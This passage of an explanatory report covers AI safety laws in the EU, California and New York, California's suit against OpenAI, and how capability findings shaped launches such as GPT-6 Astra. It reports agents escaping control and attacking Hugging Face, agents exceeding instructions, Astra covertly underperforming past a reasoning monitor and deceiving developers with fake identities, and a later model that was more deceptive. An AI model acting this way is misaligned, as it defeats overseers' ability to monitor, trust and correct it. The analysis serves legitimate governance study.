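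Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. Regulators normally get the developer's report on the model around the time of its European launch. But the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. These enforcement powers began in August 2026 and also apply to developers that didn't sign the code.

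California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the state doesn't set the capability thresholds or approve launches. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to METR's summary of the law. The same maximum applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

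Under *SB 53*, developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to halt the use they describe. An official who learned that a developer's staff were using a dangerous model would have to persuade somebody else to act.

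SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Contractors aren't protected from retaliation, which is a serious gap because developers often hire outside specialists for red-teaming.

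New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, in an amended form close to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have made an ignored finding a direct reason to stop a launch, but the amendments removed it. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

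| Law | Main duty on internal decisions | Can it stop a launch? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories also assign the four responsibilities | Yes, in the EU, though regulators would usually act after launch | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework, report on internal use and protect whistleblowers | No, it punishes broken promises and false statements | $1 million per violation |
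| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow the published framework | No, it punishes broken promises and false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The difference in fines is large enough to change a decision. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and would lose $50 million by delaying a launch. Even if it were certain to pay California's maximum fine for one violation, launching would leave it $49 million better off. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, so a one in 12 chance of paying it would cancel out the gain. Actual fines are often well below the maximum, and California could find several violations in one launch. A public finding that the company broke its word may also cost it more than the fine, especially if customers or investors react.

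SB 53 had an early test in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but interpreted its framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The dispute was therefore about how to interpret commitments that OpenAI had written itself.

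In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California did not wait for a stronger law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, both much older than SB 53. (Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other developers under the Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier.)

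The state argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved unpredictably, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The gap looks bad, though the two counts may define an incident differently.

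OpenAI responded that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The company says it will keep working with the attorney general.

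One of the state's complaints is that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it experiments with models. Good capability testing often requires this, since refusals can mask a model's abilities. The state's case is stronger on containment, because a developer that removes a model's refusals needs to be more careful about where the model runs and who is watching it. A judgment that blamed OpenAI for removing the refusals, rather than for poor isolation and monitoring, could discourage useful tests.

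The case could also make findings more important in court. In an earlier California nuisance case, an appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was hazardous. A test report can show what a developer knew and when. Executives who expect their reports to become evidence in court have a reason to act on them, but also to order fewer tests or ask for vaguer wording.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants any profits from those practices. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests and trains models, which a fine can't do. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but the count can be much higher when the violations are misleading statements. In 2022 a California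 appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, calculated at $1,250 per violation.

The suit was still at its earliest stage when Bonta promoted it in his newsletter on November 22, as described in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on its claims by early December. Because the case concerns an attack during testing, even a victory for the state would not settle whether a developer is liable for launching a model after ignoring a finding.

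### Whether legal duties make promises stronger or vaguer

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A legal duty also applies to competitors, so a company that keeps its promises is less likely to fall behind. SB 53 also requires developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days, so a developer that wants to abandon a commitment must do so openly.

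Requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks may not stop them from weakening those frameworks. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to follow its published framework but lets it adopt a weaker one. A company could therefore legally rewrite its rules shortly before a launch, although the public would see the timing.

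Critics of such laws also expect lawyers to remove specific promises. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a company broke a promise to delay any model that scores above 60 on a particular test than a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, which the company could argue it had kept. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguous wording can help the company that wrote it.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary document may not breach the legal framework, though a false statement about that promise could still be illegal.

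The evidence so far doesn't show that regulation has made frameworks vaguer overall. OpenAI's legal document has a biological threshold very similar to the one in its voluntary document, and also requires a record of why a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic attributed its retreat mainly to competitors, and might have made it even without SB 53.

Companies have the most reason to keep a promise vague when it could force a long delay, as with promises about capability thresholds and pauses. They have much less reason to be vague about procedures. A company loses little by promising that the test team's report will reach every director ten days before a launch, or that an adviser's written objection will be attached. An outsider with access to the records could easily check whether the company kept such a promise. If lawmakers required procedures like these, a finding would be harder to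 ignore quietly, though the chief executive could still overrule it.

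## Launches that findings delayed, changed or failed to stop

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case of a dangerous capability finding reaching a launch decision. Within eight weeks in 2026, the company slowed the model's development, released it with restrictions and then held back the next version. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do with a model this capable, so outsiders can compare its actions with that promise.

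### The first evidence on Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the steps the company took. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's files, but continued work that already met them. It also put monitors on every use in which Astra could take actions, including training and testing.

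OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The planned launch date was never clear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risks. But OpenAI still meant to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The finding affected when and how OpenAI would launch the model, but there is little sign that it ever put the launch in doubt.

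OpenAI did not say who reached the August 6 conclusion or who ordered the pause. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Which pauses the finding caused

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, and the causes are easy to confuse. In response to the July attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, discusses this pause together with the finding on Astra, which makes it look as if the finding caused the pause.

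| When | What OpenAI paused | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The incident |
| From August 7 | Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | The finding |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident and the finding |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A later incident |

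OpenAI explained on September 1 that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did not necessarily delay the version that launched that month.

The September pause began after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorization, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The pause was still in force when OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company gave different reasons for the two decisions.

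### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical cybersecurity level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI warned that a model at that level could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. Because the model could attack OpenAI's infrastructure before release, safeguards added at launch would come too late.

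The framework has an appendix for the High standard but none for the Critical standard. The rule was in effect a placeholder, under which OpenAI would stop until it had worked out what safety at the Critical level required.

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. By August 18, some training and testing that met the new requirements was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. Until September 1, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. Another passage in the framework covers models forecast to reach the Critical level, and requires extra safeguards during their development but not a halt. If that passage applied, OpenAI did what it had promised. On a stricter reading, a company should treat a danger it can't rule out as real, as OpenAI does with its High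 threshold for biology.

Whether OpenAI had met the condition for ending a halt also depends on what counts as specifying a standard. By September 1, it had written new requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment (making a model behave as intended). It had also said that safeguards for a model like Astra must cover misuse by attackers and unauthorized harmful actions by the model. If those requirements amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition before it formally designated the model as Critical. But it published no minimum performance level for the safeguards, and neither its August posts nor *Path to Astra* mentions the halt rule.

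OpenAI therefore followed the rule on a lenient reading, but a strict reader could fairly say that it replaced the halt with a partial pause. The partial pause may have been the better policy, because a complete halt would also have stopped research on the safeguards, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first. However, the framework did not say to pause only the work that fell short, and OpenAI did not explain why it chose the lenient reading.

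The rule was also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards before development resumes, which it can do by finishing a document. A separate part of the framework requires working safeguards during development, but it lets OpenAI judge whether they are sufficient.

### The Critical designation

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1. Some of the evidence, which is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is weaker than it appears from the main scores. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one.

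Trials on real software were more convincing. Experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed their copy lacked some of the public version's defenses, so they asked Astra to attack that version, which took another 12 hours. Starting with limited access to a hardened operating system, Astra also found unknown flaws in it and took control within 12 hours.

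Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, while the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. Since the Critical threshold is about hardened targets, OpenAI could have cited this result to justify a High rating.

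OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the higher rating. But the choice burdened the company less than the halt rule would suggest, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

### The launch of September 3

Astra launched as GPT-6 Astra two days later, four weeks after the first finding. According to the only sentence in the system card on who decided, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The wording suggests that the group and leadership agreed, but the card does not reproduce the recommendation, name the person who decided or mention any conditions the group proposed.

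Because of the finding, OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate security work and could interrupt tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

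In one test, the model refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests designed to get around its training, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would get at least one through 59 percent of the time. The test excluded OpenAI's other protections, which include filters and account bans. Four private red-teaming companies tested the model with those protections in place and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

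Another set of findings cast doubt on the tests themselves but did not stop the launch. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on a hazardous-knowledge exam and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

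The framework has no capability threshold for this ability, but if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up anyway. OpenAI answered that the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. This argument is reasonable but relies heavily on behavior in tests, and a model that can hide its intentions from monitors may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra during longer tasks, and noted that it had limited time.

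The institute published a more worrying result on September 28, after the launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate the danger. There is no public sign that OpenAI withdrew the model in response.

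### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and it scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, adds that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what users asked for.

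The Associated Press called this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI cancelled this version but planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

The tests measured how the model tended to behave, not what it could do. But OpenAI had written on September 1 that models with cybersecurity skills like Astra's needed a very high standard of alignment as a safeguard, with monitoring as a second layer. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable as its predecessor, a poor alignment score meant that one of the safeguards required for release had failed.

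OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but the reports don't say whether Jain, Sam Altman or someone else made the final decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. The framework assigns such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI did not publish the scores or the bar that the model had missed.

The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI probably acted because its staff were worried about the model and someone with authority listened. Publicity about a model too dangerous to release is a less likely motive because, as Jackson points out, investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

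Outside researchers welcomed the decision but could not check it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

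### Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the ASL-3 safeguards that its policy called for when a model might seriously help people make biological or chemical weapons. In one trial, volunteers who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold for those safeguards, though it did not think the trial proved that the model had crossed it.

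Under the policy then in force, that uncertainty was enough to call for the stronger protections, and Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan had the authority to decide. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests in real time, and tightened security around the model's files. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 came out the same day without these added protections.

The finding is not known to have delayed the launch. Anthropic had warned three months earlier that its next model might need ASL-3, so it had time to prepare. It had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch. The public record doesn't show whether Opus 4 would have met the older standard, or what Amodei and Kaplan would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

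Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a much more restricted release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

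Anthropic's leadership limited the release of Mythos Preview on its own judgment. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, as Anthropic wrote in the model's system card. The policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking a rule, and the restriction depended on leadership's willingness to act on the finding. Anthropic has not published who made the decision or whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part. The model was also expensive to run, which made a small release easier to accept. By August, Anthropic had a Mythos model on general sale.

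Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause that month. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios said that both companies were slowing or limiting some releases but neither was stopping.

### Google DeepMind and an OpenAI model with public files

Google DeepMind's framework sets early warning levels below its capability thresholds. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early warning level for cybersecurity, so a later version might reach the threshold within months. Google sped up its work on safeguards and kept the model available. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google released it that August with additional safeguards as a precaution.

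Neither finding is known to have delayed a launch. Google's framework left the approval of safeguards to the "appropriate" corporate governance body, so outsiders don't know who accepted the remaining risk. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's test report about three weeks later.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests, because the release could not be reversed once anyone could download the model's files. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this copy fell short of the High threshold. This supported the launch, and OpenAI released the model on August 5, less than four weeks after the postponement.

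### The Deployment Safety Board

Before OpenAI had a safety framework, it and Microsoft shared a review body called the Deployment Safety Board. The two companies had agreed that the board would approve releases of their most capable models, but at least one launch went ahead without its approval.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not first gotten the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it gave approval afterward.

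The journalist Keach Hagey describes two other disputes in a 2025 biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

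These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with Altman or OpenAI, and a misunderstanding could explain some of them. The companies never published the board's full rules, so outsiders can't tell which launches needed its approval. Nobody has reported a dangerous capability finding in any of these cases, but the reviews that might have produced one came late or may not have happened.

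### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. Employees told The Washington Post that the test team had about a week for its work, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been squeezed and said the company was rethinking its approach.

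The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion was medium, and its framework permitted launches at medium or below. The two accounts conflict over whether the rushed tests reached the correct answer or the finding came too late for the people who decided to launch. OpenAI has not published the early results that its leadership saw, which could show which account is right.

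### Why public cases are a biased sample

Developers like to announce that they held back a dangerous model, because it makes them look responsible and the model look powerful. They have little reason to announce that they launched a model despite a worrying result. Suppose findings change 40 out of 100 launches, developers publicize 30 of those, and leaks and lawsuits reveal 6 of the 60 launches that went ahead unchanged. The public would know of 36 cases, and findings would have changed 83 percent of them, about twice the true rate of 40 percent.

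Other kinds of secrecy make findings look less effective than they are. A team that discovers a problem months before launch can fix it without anyone calling it a delay. The two delays that Zico Kolter described under oath are not in the comparison below because nobody has publicly identified the models. There may be many more delays that nobody has been asked about under oath.

OpenAI also appears here more often than its competitors, but that doesn't mean it handles findings worse. It has had more public departures and lawsuits than most of them, and it published more about Astra than other developers usually publish about a launch. A company that never discloses a dispute would not appear here.

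In the known cases, findings usually led to extra safeguards or narrower access. The only cancelled launch was for one version of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI planned to reuse that model's base. The written rules were a poor guide to how drastic the outcome was. No threshold required the restrictions on Mythos Preview, the most restricted release, while the explicit order to halt development led to a partial pause and a launch four weeks later.

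| Launch | Finding | Who received it and who decided | What the rules required | Outcome | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in Bing, 2022 | None known | Microsoft went ahead; the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it later | The board's approval | Unchanged | Who at Microsoft approved the test |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None known | OpenAI's leadership decided | Disputed | Unchanged | The board's full rules |
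| GPT-4o, 2024 | Medium risk for persuasion, possibly higher in later analysis | Test team reported; leadership decided | A rating of medium or below | Unchanged | The results leadership saw before launch |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 safeguards | More safeguards | Whether it met the older security standard |
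| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | Early warning level for weapons of mass destruction | An unnamed governance body | A response plan | More safeguards | Who accepted the remaining risk |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Below the High threshold, even after harmful training | Safety Advisory Group reviewed; Altman announced the delay | Tests before launch | Delayed, then launched | What prompted the extra tests |
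| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Found serious flaws in all major operating systems and browsers | Anthropic's leadership | No restriction | Restricted | The roles of the board and the Trust |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Critical cybersecurity capability | Safety Advisory Group advised; leadership decided | Halt until OpenAI specified Critical safeguards, then sufficient safeguards | Delayed, restricted and given more safeguards | The group's recommendation and how OpenAI read the halt rule |
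| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Poor alignment, including deception | Researchers raised concerns; decider not named | Sufficient safeguards | Stopped, with the base model kept for later versions | The scores, the bar and the decider |
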